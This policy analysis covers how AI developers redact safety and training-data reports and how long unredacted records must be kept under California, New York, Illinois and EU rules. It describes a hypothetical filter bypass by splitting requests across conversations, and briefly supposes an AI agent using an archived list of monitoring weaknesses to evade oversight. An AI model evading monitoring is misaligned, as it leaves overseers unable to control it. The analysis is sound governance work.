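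Many developers haven't completed the form. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January for summaries by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2, 2025. The researchers graded five documents from other developers against 242 criteria. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model, which may not have been meant as an official summary, scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had responded to a question about whether certain public data had gone into the model by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

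A provider can earn high grades for filling in the form well even if readers learn little from it. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, earned 87% and 95% for a summary that had to disclose relatively little. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz later wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that the template has significant shortcomings but is the best available chance to see what goes into leading models.

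The AI Office began enforcing the duty in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent requests about training data to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with it. It sent questions about safety and security separately. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to August 24. That is more likely to be right than Mondaq's date of August 29, because the press had reported the requests by August 26.

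A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission says it won't check whether particular content went into a model. These checks are therefore unlikely to catch a provider that leaves out one awkward source.

### What synthetic data keeps and loses

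Synthetic data consists of artificial records, usually produced by a program that has learned the patterns in the real ones. It can preserve averages and common combinations of values well enough for an outsider to learn how the real dataset is organised or to test software, but it is much less reliable for rare cases.

Model K's test shows how artificial data can match the original totals but lose a rare case that matters. In the real test, 5% of requests were split across two conversations and 4.5% got through the filter, and these were almost the same requests. A crude generator might reproduce both percentages but miss the connection between them. Only 0.225% of its requests (5% of 4.5%) would then be both split and successful, so 200 artificial records would contain fewer than one such request on average, compared with nine in the original.

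Better generators capture more connections, but this trades off against privacy. *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) tested a range of generators and found that the synthetic data either failed to stop attackers from inferring things about real people or lost much of its usefulness. It also found it hard to predict which patterns would survive. An evaluator who finds no problem in a synthetic dataset therefore can't tell whether the original had none or had one that the generator dropped.

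Repeating the process makes the loss worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models on the output of earlier ones and found that the rare parts of the original data disappeared first. A developer that publishes one round of synthetic records would lose less, but the rare parts would still be the first to go.

Some synthetic data generators come with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. This protects patients well, but it also means that if one transcript in a million shows a model helping with a weapon, the published data will look almost the same with or without it.

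A more basic objection to using synthetic data as safety evidence is that an artificial transcript does not record anything a model did. If a developer published 1,000 synthetic conversations in which its filter worked, readers would learn very little about the filter. A developer can still use synthetic transcripts to show an auditor what format to expect, provided it labels them as synthetic.

The US Census Bureau has let researchers write their analysis code using synthetic versions of some confidential surveys and business records. Staff then ran the same code on the real data and released the results after a privacy check. An AI developer could do the same with chat logs, though the evaluator would need some assurance that the developer had run her code on the complete data.

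### Reading the original without taking a copy

Evaluators usually need to search the real data to find a fault that is both rare and serious. In 2023, for example, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to more than five billion images. Outside experts confirmed more than 1,000, or roughly one in every six million images in the collection. A random sample would have needed about 17 million images for a 95% chance of including one of the confirmed images. Thiel found them by narrowing the collection with an automated classifier and then matching images against databases of known abuse material.

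He could do this because the collection was public. To search a private dataset, an evaluator needs the developer's permission, and the developer will want to stop her from taking anything away. She usually works on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a room where she can't use a phone. The developer may also check her notes before she leaves.

Courts have already used such arrangements for training data. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement agreed on terms for inspecting its data on a secured computer at the company's premises. The New York Times and other newspapers searched the data separately, on machines that OpenAI provided. In November, the Times's lawyers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours on the search and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their results. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.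 OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

Whoever was at fault, the episode shows the risk of working on the other side's computer. An evaluator should at least be able to keep her search programs and results in storage that the developer can't alter. If the developer has published a fingerprint of the dataset, she can also check that the data in the room matches it.

Supervised access takes more work than providing a sample. Someone has to prepare the room, watch the visitor and review her notes, and few evaluators can spend weeks at every developer. But searching the full dataset can be much quicker than sampling it. An evaluator with access to Model K's 200 transcripts could find the nine in which the filter failed and read them in an afternoon. She would soon notice that each request had been split across two conversations, and she could report that the filter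 has a serious weakness without taking any transcripts out of the room.

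## How long must the unredacted record be kept, and what must it contain?

An evaluator can read Model K's 200 transcripts only if the developer still has them. California, New York and Illinois require developers to keep the information they redact for five years, and the EU Code of Practice sets a ten-year period for some records. These rules cover different records and their retention periods start from different events, so a developer could comply with all of them and still have deleted the transcripts an investigator needs.

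### Five years from when?

Section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code requires a developer that redacts a document to "retain the unredacted information for five years", but it doesn't specify when the five years start. The natural starting point is the day the developer publishes the redacted document, because the developer must describe and justify the redaction in that version. But a developer might count from the day it made the redaction, perhaps weeks earlier, and an official might argue that the five years restart each time the developer republishes the document.

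New York's final act and the Illinois act repeat California's sentence almost word for word, so they have the same gap. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would require the unredacted record to be kept for at least five years "from the date of such publication".

The phrase "unredacted information" covers the text that the developer removed, and perhaps the whole original document, but it doesn't clearly cover the evidence behind that text. Model K's developer would have to keep the sentence reporting that nine harmful requests got through, but not necessarily the nine conversations.

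A developer that loses the originals may not face a penalty. The final New York act, as printed by the New York State Senate, lists the violations for which the attorney general can sue, and failing to keep a record isn't among them. California's list also omits it. Under New York's 2025 text, a first failure to keep the required records could have cost a developer up to $10 million. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. Even without a penalty, a California developer has a reason to keep the originals, because without them it would struggle to prove in court that a redaction was necessary.

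### Counting from the end of deployment

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a developer to keep its unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was "made available for commercial, public, or foreseeably public use plus five years". The same period would have applied to test records and audit reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but New York's legislature set a similar retention period in the RAISE Act the following year.

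Requiring developers to keep the unredacted original for five years after they withdraw a model would prevent them from deleting the record while people still use the model. Under SB 53, a developer that published a redacted report in 2026 could have deleted the original by 2032, even if it still sold the model.

How long the records must be kept therefore depends on what counts as deployment. Under New York's 2025 text, reproduced by AGORA, deployment included most of a developer's own use of a model, but not training or evaluation. A company that stopped selling a model but kept using it for office work would have had to keep the records until five years after that use ended. In the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, deployment means making a model available to a third party, so internal use alone doesn't extend the period.

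New York's March 2026 amendments dropped the retention period tied to deployment. Illinois has one only for audit reports. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a large developer to keep these unredacted "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". It's unclear which model this means, because the audit covers a company's compliance and not a single model. McDermott's law firm alert, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, refers to "the model's deployment". Read literally, though, the Illinois clause could apply as long as the developer has any frontier model on the market. The FRONTIER Act's wording, "a frontier model of such developer", fits that broader reading even better.

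A cautious developer can avoid the question by keeping every audit report indefinitely. It will receive only about one a year, so storing them will cost little.

Both laws are harder to apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download. If a developer takes down the download page, it has arguably stopped making the model available. The five years would then begin even though thousands of people might still be running their own copies.

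### Ten years in the EU

The EU Code's ten-year retention period starts when a developer places the model on the market. Under the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into AI systems, its evaluations and their results, and its safety mitigations. Under the transparency chapter, also reproduced by AGORA, signatories must keep superseded versions of a model's documentation until the same date.

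Withdrawing the model doesn't change this date. The EU retention period is therefore longer than "deployment plus five years" if the model is on the market for less than five years, and shorter if the model stays longer. Because the end date is fixed at release, a developer that replaces a version of its documentation in the ninth year needs to keep the old version for only one more year.

Signatories to the Code must keep incident records for a separate period of at least five years from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later. They must also keep track of their key decisions about risk, but the measure gives no retention period for those records. These may be the most revealing records, since they could explain why a developer released a model despite a bad test result.

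A developer outside the EU can't avoid the ten-year rule entirely by declining to sign the Code, because Article 54 of the AI Act generally requires it to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative must keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

### One model's deletion dates

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code publishes redacted documents and releases a model on March 1, 2026. It offers the model in the EU and all three states from the first day, and it leaves its safety framework online unchanged. On March 1, 2029, it withdraws the model and stops using it internally, and it has no other frontier model on the market after that. No court or investigator has asked it to preserve anything.

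The table counts SB 53's five years from publication, the most natural reading. It treats the anniversary as the last day of each period, so the developer can delete the record the next day. For the bills and the repealed text, it shows what the date would have been if they had applied from the start.

| Rule | Record | Counted from | Earliest deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Redacted information | Publication | March 2, 2031 |
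| New York, final act | Redacted information in the framework | January 1, 2027 | January 2, 2032 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Redacted information in the framework | January 1, 2028 | January 2, 2033 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit report | Withdrawal | March 2, 2034 |
| EU Code | Descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards | Release | March 2, 2036 |
| EU Code | Record of an incident on March 1, 2029, written that day | Incident | March 2, 2034 |
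| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Redacted information | Publication | March 2, 2031 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Audit report | Withdrawal | March 2, 2034 |
| New York, 2025 text (replaced) | Safety protocol and test records | Withdrawal | March 2, 2034 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, test records and audit report | Withdrawal | March 2, 2034 |

The New York and Illinois dates for the framework are the least certain. Neither act was in effect in March 2026, so the developer could say that it didn't publish the framework "to comply" with them. But New York will require large developers to have a framework online from January 1, 2027, and Illinois from January 1, 2028. If the old framework is still online on those dates, the table counts it as published then. The developer's 2026 transparency report probably falls outside both acts, which require a report only when a developer deploys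 a new or substantially modified model.

If the developer had released a successor before 2029, the audit reports might have no deletion date under the broader reading of the Illinois act and the federal bill.

A developer covered by both California law and the Code will probably find it easier to keep everything until 2036 than to sort its files by which rule applies. But only SB 1047 and New York's 2025 text clearly required detailed test records, and neither is in force.

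### What happened to New York's replication standard

The 2025 text required a developer to record its tests and results in a way "that provides sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to record them "as and when reasonably possible" and keep the information until five years after deployment ended. The wording came almost unchanged from SB 1047.

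The final act's sections on transparency and reporting no longer include the requirement. They require only summaries of risk assessments and their results. Illinois also requires developers to provide these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That should help researchers compare summaries from many developers, but nobody can repeat a test from its summary.

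The lost standard was demanding, but it covered the testing procedure and not the result. An outsider could repeat Model K's testing procedure exactly on a later version of the model and find no failures. She wouldn't know whether the original testers had made a mistake or the developer had since fixed the filter.

### What a usable record contains

Suppose an investigator asks in 2030 why Model K's developer redacted its test result. If the developer had kept only the original paragraph, she could read that nine harmful requests got through, but she couldn't check the count or find out what the developer had known when it made the cut. A more useful file would contain the following:

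| Item | What Model K's developer would keep |
|---|---|
| Document versions | The published report, the uncut original and every earlier version, each with a date |
| Reason for the cut | The ground, the harm the developer expected, any narrower cut it considered, and who approved the decision |
| Test settings | The 200 requests, any other instructions to the model, the number of attempts, the randomness setting and the grading rules |
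| Outputs | All 200 transcripts, with each grade and who or what assigned it |
| Model and safeguard | The exact versions of the model and the pathogen filter in the test, and whether customers received the same ones |
| Later changes | When the developer fixed the weakness, and whether it then restored the text |

SB 1047 and New York's 2025 text required developers to keep the date of every revision to their safety protocols. The EU Code requires a changelog for each update to a framework or Model Report, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the document changed. Zhu found that developers often leave material changes out of their accounts of what changed, so a changelog can't replace the old versions.

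The developer should record a fuller reason for each redaction in its own files than it gives the public. It may have had to write "description of the technique redacted: public safety" in the published report, but it can explain the technique in the private record. It should write this explanation when it makes the redaction, because one written after an investigation begins is much less convincing.

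The developer should record the test settings, because small changes to them can produce different scores. A model that refuses a request once may answer it on the tenth attempt, or after someone gives it a search tool. If another AI model graded the answers, the developer should record that model's version too.

A product name doesn't identify a model precisely enough, because a developer can update the model or its filters without changing the name. A fingerprint of the weights would identify the version without revealing the weights. An investigator who had the weights themselves could rerun the test. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Neither the state laws nor the Code expressly requires this.

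Developers should keep the transcripts even if they keep the weights. Models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run of Model K's test might produce seven failures or eleven. Neither result would show that the original count of nine was wrong.

A developer also can't wait to start keeping records until it knows which ones will be important. The EU Code's recitals warn that information about the causes of an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of the incident. Anthropic's staff didn't find the January 2026 case of unauthorised access until August, and they might never have found it if the company had routinely deleted transcripts after six months.

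### Privacy law

Privacy law often requires companies to delete data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purpose. People can also ask the company to erase their data in many circumstances. The company can refuse if EU or member-state law obliges it to keep the data, but SB 53 is an American law and the Code is voluntary, so neither qualifies. A developer that wanted to keep a European user's chats for five years because of SB 53 would need another justification, such as defending a legal claim.

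The Code's five-year period for keeping incident records applies "without prejudice to Union law", so EU privacy law takes precedence where the two conflict. The conflict is smaller in California, where privacy law also limits how long companies may keep personal information but doesn't stop them from complying with other state laws.

Test records cause few privacy problems. Model K's testers wrote the 200 requests themselves, so the transcripts contain no customer secrets, and the developer can replace the testers' names with codes.

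Personal information is harder to remove from incident records, because an investigator may need to know whether one person made 40 dangerous requests or 40 people made one each. The developer can preserve that information by giving each account a code and later deleting the list that links codes to names. This won't always conceal who someone is, because they may have mentioned their home town or employer in a chat. The developer might have to remove those details too, even if they would help explain what the person was trying to do.

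Collecting less can avoid some of these conflicts. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to keep certain customer records for seven years, but it would have let them ask for a company's contact details instead of an individual's.

### The risk of theft

A complete archive would contain everything the developer redacted for safety, including working methods of defeating its safeguards. The longer the archive is kept, the more likely it is to be stolen at some point. A hypothetical 2% annual risk of theft would mean a total risk of about 10% over five years, 15% over eight and 18% over ten. Nobody knows the true annual risk.

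The harm a theft could do usually falls as the record ages, however. The developer may have fixed many of the weaknesses by then, and a compute figure that would have interested rivals in 2026 may no longer matter to them by 2036. The main exceptions are techniques that also work on other companies' models, and biological information that remains dangerous whatever happens to the model.

A developer can therefore keep failure rates, settings and grades in an ordinary company archive, and put the few transcripts that would help an attacker on an encrypted offline drive that takes two employees to unlock. Few people would need the drive, because most questions about a test concern how often a safeguard failed, not the exact words that defeated it.

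The developer should also keep its own AI models out of the archive. Companies increasingly let AI agents search internal documents, and an agent that found a list of weaknesses in the company's monitoring could use it to evade that monitoring. For the same reason, the developer shouldn't train models on the archive.

Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor to copy or keep any of the materials, so the evidence behind an audit may be lost if the developer's archive is destroyed or deleted. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive the unredacted originals of redacted publications. This second copy would protect against loss but give thieves another target.

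### When a court stops deletion

The dates in the table apply when nobody has sued the developer or begun to investigate it. In the United States, a company must normally preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even without a court order. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

A court order can also require a developer to keep far more than safety records. In May 2025, the judge handling evidence in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. OpenAI normally erased such chats within 30 days, and it objected that the order endangered its users' privacy. The order stopped applying to new chats that September, but OpenAI still had to keep much of what it had already saved.

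The newspapers had a legitimate reason to want the chats, which might have shown ChatGPT reproducing their articles. But most of the people whose chats OpenAI kept had nothing to do with the dispute. A developer has a better chance of persuading a judge to issue a narrower order if its archive is well organised, because it can then show where the relevant records are. Otherwise, it may have to save every log.

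### Logs that reveal tampering

Encryption and locked rooms can protect records from thieves, but they don't stop the developer from changing them. A tamper-evident log can make such changes visible. Staff add new entries to the end of the log, and each entry contains a fingerprint computed from the one before it. If someone alters an entry from 2026, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry.

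The developer could still rewrite the whole chain from that point onwards. To prevent this, it can give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, every week. A rewritten chain wouldn't match the fingerprints the auditor already had. Web browsers use public logs built on a similar principle to help detect fraudulent website security certificates.

Such a log can also accommodate privacy laws that require a developer to erase records. The developer adds a random string to each record, as it would for a dataset fingerprint, then stores the record separately and puts only the fingerprint in the log. If it later has to erase the record, it deletes both the record and the string, then logs the date and the reason. The chain remains intact, and the auditor can see that a record existed and why the developer deleted it. The developer can do the same when a retention period ends.

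The log can't restore a deleted record, and neither the log nor a dataset fingerprint can show that the developer recorded everything honestly. A developer would find it harder to leave out a test if the testing software automatically logged every run as it started, before anyone knew the result.

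## Who can overrule a redaction?

If a developer has kept good records, an investigator may be able to prove that a redaction was unjustified. Officials in California and New York could then seek a fine, but their AI safety laws don't expressly let them make the developer publish the missing text. The European Commission has more power, though mostly over other documents. Three older systems have working procedures for challenging a redaction: US freedom-of-information cases, the European Union's review of drug trial reports, and the EU's rules for large online platforms.

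### Fines in California and New York

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* reproduces the penalty section of SB 53. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or transmit "a compliant document", makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

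The section doesn't mention redactions, so the attorney general would have to argue that a document with an unnecessary or unexplained redaction isn't compliant. That argument seems right, because the redaction clause sets conditions for the document. But it's unclear whether several improper redactions in one document count as one violation or several. The penalty applies only to large developers, although the redaction clause also covers smaller frontier developers.

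California's general unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and the court could perhaps order a developer to publish a corrected document. The developer would probably argue that the legislature chose fines as the remedy for breaking SB 53. Even if that argument succeeded, the attorney general could subpoena the unredacted original during an investigation, and a judge could read it in private.

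New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Mintz (2025) had put the maximum penalty at $30 million. The final act rules out private lawsuits but preserves remedies under existing law, including the attorney general's power to seek a court order against a business that breaks the law repeatedly or persistently. That power could cover the same bad redaction made in several reports, though it might not cover a single one.

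A researcher who suspects that a redaction hides a failed test can complain to officials in either state, but neither act gives her the right to ask a judge to review the redaction.

### The accusation against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. This is the best-known public accusation under SB 53, and it doesn't concern a redaction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group said this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, which OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place.

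OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement to conclude that the model lacked it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Nolan did not report a formal complaint.

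The Midas Project could make its case because it could read both the framework and the system card. If OpenAI had redacted the rule about safeguards, outsiders could not have compared what the company promised with what it did. A bad redaction can therefore prevent the complaint that would lead an official to examine the redaction.

### What the European Commission can order

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, a far greater deterrent than California's $1 million per violation.

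Under Article 93, the Commission can also tell a provider to comply with Article 53, which includes the duty to publish a training-data summary. If a provider left required information out of that summary, the Commission could demand a corrected version and fine the provider for refusing.

The Commission's power over safety documents is less clear. The duty to publish summaries of frameworks and Model Reports comes from the voluntary Code of Practice. Article 93 lets the Commission demand compliance, but it doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the act's main duties on systemic risk. The Commission could tell a signatory that an excessively redacted summary breaks the Code, and might then doubt that the company was meeting its legal duties. But it has no express power to rewrite the summary or publish the missing passage itself.

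### What an employee can do

An employee who has read the original can alert officials to a redaction that outsiders have no reason to question. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 protects the employees it covers from retaliation for such reports. An employee who faces retaliation can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) notes that she can obtain only an injunction and attorneys' fees. California's older whistleblower law may also offer her compensation.

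SB 53 protects an employee who reports to officials or to certain people inside the company, but not one who reports to a journalist. The protection also depends on what the employee reports. An unjustified redaction in a required framework may violate the act, but the same redaction in a voluntary risk report might not, unless it made a published statement misleading or concealed a specific and substantial danger.

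Mintz pointed out that New York's bill had no whistleblower protections when it was awaiting the governor's signature. The state's general labour law may still protect an employee who reports a violation to a public body.

The EU goes further in one respect. Its whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or who reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Such a whistleblower could reveal a redacted passage without waiting for an official to order its release, but would be taking a considerable risk, because a court might later decide that the danger wasn't serious enough.

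### The Vaughn index

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agencies' records, with exemptions for material such as classified information and trade secrets. In the early 1970s, the law professor Robert Vaughn asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The commission refused and gave only general reasons. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court objected that Vaughn couldn't argue effectively about documents that only the government had seen.

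The court required an itemised list, now called a Vaughn index. In it, the agency identifies each document or passage it has withheld, cites an exemption and explains why the exemption applies. The requester can then challenge particular entries. If an explanation isn't convincing, the judge can read the original in private and order the agency to release it.

The law puts the burden of proof on the agency, and the judge doesn't have to defer to its decision. The agency must also release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Under that rule, Model K's developer would have struggled to justify withholding its filter's failure rate, because it could easily have separated the rate from the method of defeating the filter.

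An index can still be vague, and agencies usually produce one only after someone sues. Judges don't have to inspect the originals and often accept an agency's national security claims. When a case involves thousands of documents, a court may allow an index of a representative sample, which raises the same problems as sampling test records.

An agency can sometimes refuse to confirm that a record exists if confirming it would reveal exempt information, but it has to defend that refusal in court. A developer that leaves a redaction unmarked because its existence is sensitive may never have to defend that decision to anyone.

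The act applies to records held by federal agencies, so it doesn't reach a developer's private files.

### How the European Medicines Agency reviews cuts

The European Medicines Agency evaluates drugs for sale across the EU. Since 2016 it has published the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications. A company proposes redactions and lists the location, text and reason for each one in a table. The agency accepts or refuses each redaction.

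According to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018), companies made 454 proposals to redact commercially confidential information in the first year. The agency accepted 24% and refused 76%. It published about 1.3 million pages from 54 applications, and only 134 of those pages had commercial redactions.

The agency refused 345 proposed redactions, some for more than one reason. In 216 cases the company hadn't justified the redaction sufficiently, and in 172, about half, the information was already public. The agency cited the public interest in only 57 cases, so most refusals didn't require it to weigh secrecy against public benefit. A reviewer of AI documents could likewise reject many bad claims by checking what the developer and its rivals had already published.

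The agency did accept redactions of detailed laboratory methods, future development plans and some manufacturing details, all of which a competitor could use. AI risk reports may contain a higher proportion of real secrets than clinical reports, which mostly describe how a company tested a drug on people. A reviewer of AI documents might therefore accept more than a quarter of proposed redactions.

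Companies seem to have become less likely to propose commercial redactions. They proposed them in 28 of the 54 applications in the first year. For Covid-19 products, they did so in 7 of 46, and the agency accepted redactions in three, according to slides from the European Medicines Agency (2023). Companies may have learned what the agency would refuse, but intense public interest in Covid-19 products may also have discouraged them from asking.

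A company that disagrees can go to court. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* (2025), if the company seeks a temporary order, the agency publishes the report with the disputed redactions in place, then replaces it after the court rules on the request. This protects a possible secret without delaying the rest of the report.

Members of the public can challenge the agency's decisions separately, by requesting documents. Altius' *EU General Court* describes a case in which a man requested three documents about BioNTech's vaccine. The agency released more text after he objected to its first redactions, but kept some text redacted. He sued, and the court held that the agency didn't have to disclose the technical data.

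The agency doesn't publish its assessments of proposed redactions, so readers can't see why it accepted one. SB 53 is better on this point, at least as written, because it requires developers to explain their redactions publicly.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services every year and commission an independent audit. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces Article 42, which gives these companies three months after receiving the audit report to publish it with their risk assessment.

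A platform may remove information from the public version of its reports if it is confidential or could create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. It must give the full reports to the Commission and a national regulator, with a statement of reasons for the cuts. Officials can therefore compare the two versions and judge the reasons.

In its guidance on the article, the European Commission says that platforms should redact only exceptionally and justify every cut individually. They should mark where they have removed text, because "silent redactions" hide whether anything is missing. To claim confidentiality, a platform must show that:

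- only a limited number of people know the information;
- disclosure could cause serious harm;
- the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public interest in publication.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform can't justify withholding a report by claiming that all of it is confidential. The European Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as an infringement and fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order the platform to correct the infringement, so it could probably force the platform to publish the redacted text.

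### X's risk report

These powers achieve little if officials don't use them, as a dispute over the social network X shows. A journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk report on September 26, 2023, less than two weeks after X submitted it. The Commission refused. X published a redacted version on November 27, 2024, the last day allowed. The journalist complained that this version left out "key parts", according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*.

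The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission to assess the report itself, including the passages X had removed. The Commission declined. It presumed that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and its own investigation of the company, and said it "has not contested" X's redactions. That could mean officials had examined the redactions and agreed with them, or had chosen not to object. The Commission had earlier told the Ombudsman that it generally assesses platforms' redactions and the reasons for them, but it hadn't shared any assessment of X's.

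In her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), issued on May 7, the European Ombudsman found maladministration and rejected the Commission's argument that wanting to understand a platform's risks is a private interest. She said that EU institutions must make their own assessment even when they consult the company that wrote a document. The Commission's concern about releasing evidence during an investigation was reasonable, but its private-interest argument was less persuasive.

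Her finding isn't binding, as MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes. More than two and a half years after the journalist's request, the Commission still hadn't assessed X's redactions in a form he could challenge. The AI Office could end up in the same position if it received complete Model Reports but never examined what developers removed from the public summaries.

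### Applying these procedures to AI documents

Developers could start listing their reasons for each redaction in a table without any new institution. SB 53 already requires an explanation of each redaction, and a table would make it harder to cover several different cuts with one vague phrase. The table for Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 would have needed only five rows.

A reviewer could add a decision to each row, as the European Medicines Agency does. For Model K, the result might look like this:

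| Passage the developer wants to cut | Developer's reason | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The exact computing figure | Rivals could estimate training costs | Accepted, but publish "more than 10^26" |
| The use of a classifier to filter training data | Rivals could copy the method | Refused: classifiers are standard, and only the cut-off and list need protection |
| The filter's failure rates | Attackers would learn that a reliable trick exists | Refused: readers need the rates to judge the conclusion |
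| The method of splitting a request | Attackers could use it immediately | Accepted for 90 days, then review |

The last row includes a deadline, which developers could also adopt now. A redaction that protects an unfixed weakness should expire or come up for review on a stated date, so that nobody forgets to restore the text once the weakness is fixed.

It is harder to find someone other than the developer to decide what can be redacted. An invited reviewer could do it if the developer agreed in advance to follow her rulings, but the developer could end the arrangement after a ruling it disliked. A regulator would need the full text, staff who understand it, and authority to refuse a redaction. The AI Office should have the full text but has no clear authority to refuse redactions, and SB 53 gives California's officials neither the full text nor that authority.

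The European Medicines Agency also has leverage over companies because they need the EU's approval to sell their drugs. Most AI developers don't need a government's approval before they release a model, so a reviewer would need the power to impose a large fine or get a court order. The right to appeal to a judge would also matter, because a regulator might be too friendly to the company or too careless with its secrets.

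### Would review be too slow?

Developers can object that case-by-case review would take too long to be useful. Anthropic's policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months. According to *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024), a review at the European Medicines Agency can take up to 84 days, and publication is due within 120 days of the scientific committee's opinion on the drug. On that schedule, a ruling on one AI report could arrive just as the developer published the next. X's first risk report took more than 14 months to reach the public in any form.

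Publication can also stall when a reviewer is short of staff, as it has at the European Medicines Agency. The agency missed its original publication deadline in the first year because of limited resources. It suspended its clinical data publication programme in 2018, according to Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies Ahead Of Relaunching Clinical Data Transparency*, and later made an exception for Covid-19 medicines. According to the agency's *Clinical data publication* page, the programme resumed for other medicines with new active substances that received an opinion from September 2023 onwards. The French drug bulletin Prescrire separately complained that the agency's queues, staggered releases and pauses for company lawsuits had considerably increased response times for document requests.

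But a review needn't delay the model or the report. The developer could publish with its proposed redactions, and the reviewer could rule afterwards. If she rejected a redaction, the developer would restore the text or ask a court to protect it. Reviewing a handful of redactions should be much quicker than reviewing a drug company's clinical reports, which averaged about 24,000 pages per application in the agency's first year. Anthropic already asks external reviewers to comment on a whole risk report within 30 days.

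A late ruling would still be useful because developers tend to redact the same kinds of information each time. If a reviewer ruled that a failure rate must stay in one report, the developer would need a new reason to cut the equivalent rate from the next.

A reviewer should rule quickly on commercial claims and test scores, but accuracy matters more than speed when a passage could help an attacker. She should leave dangerous technical details redacted until she has had time to examine them, because a developer can restore a wrongly redacted passage later, but nobody can make a published method of defeating a biological filter secret again.
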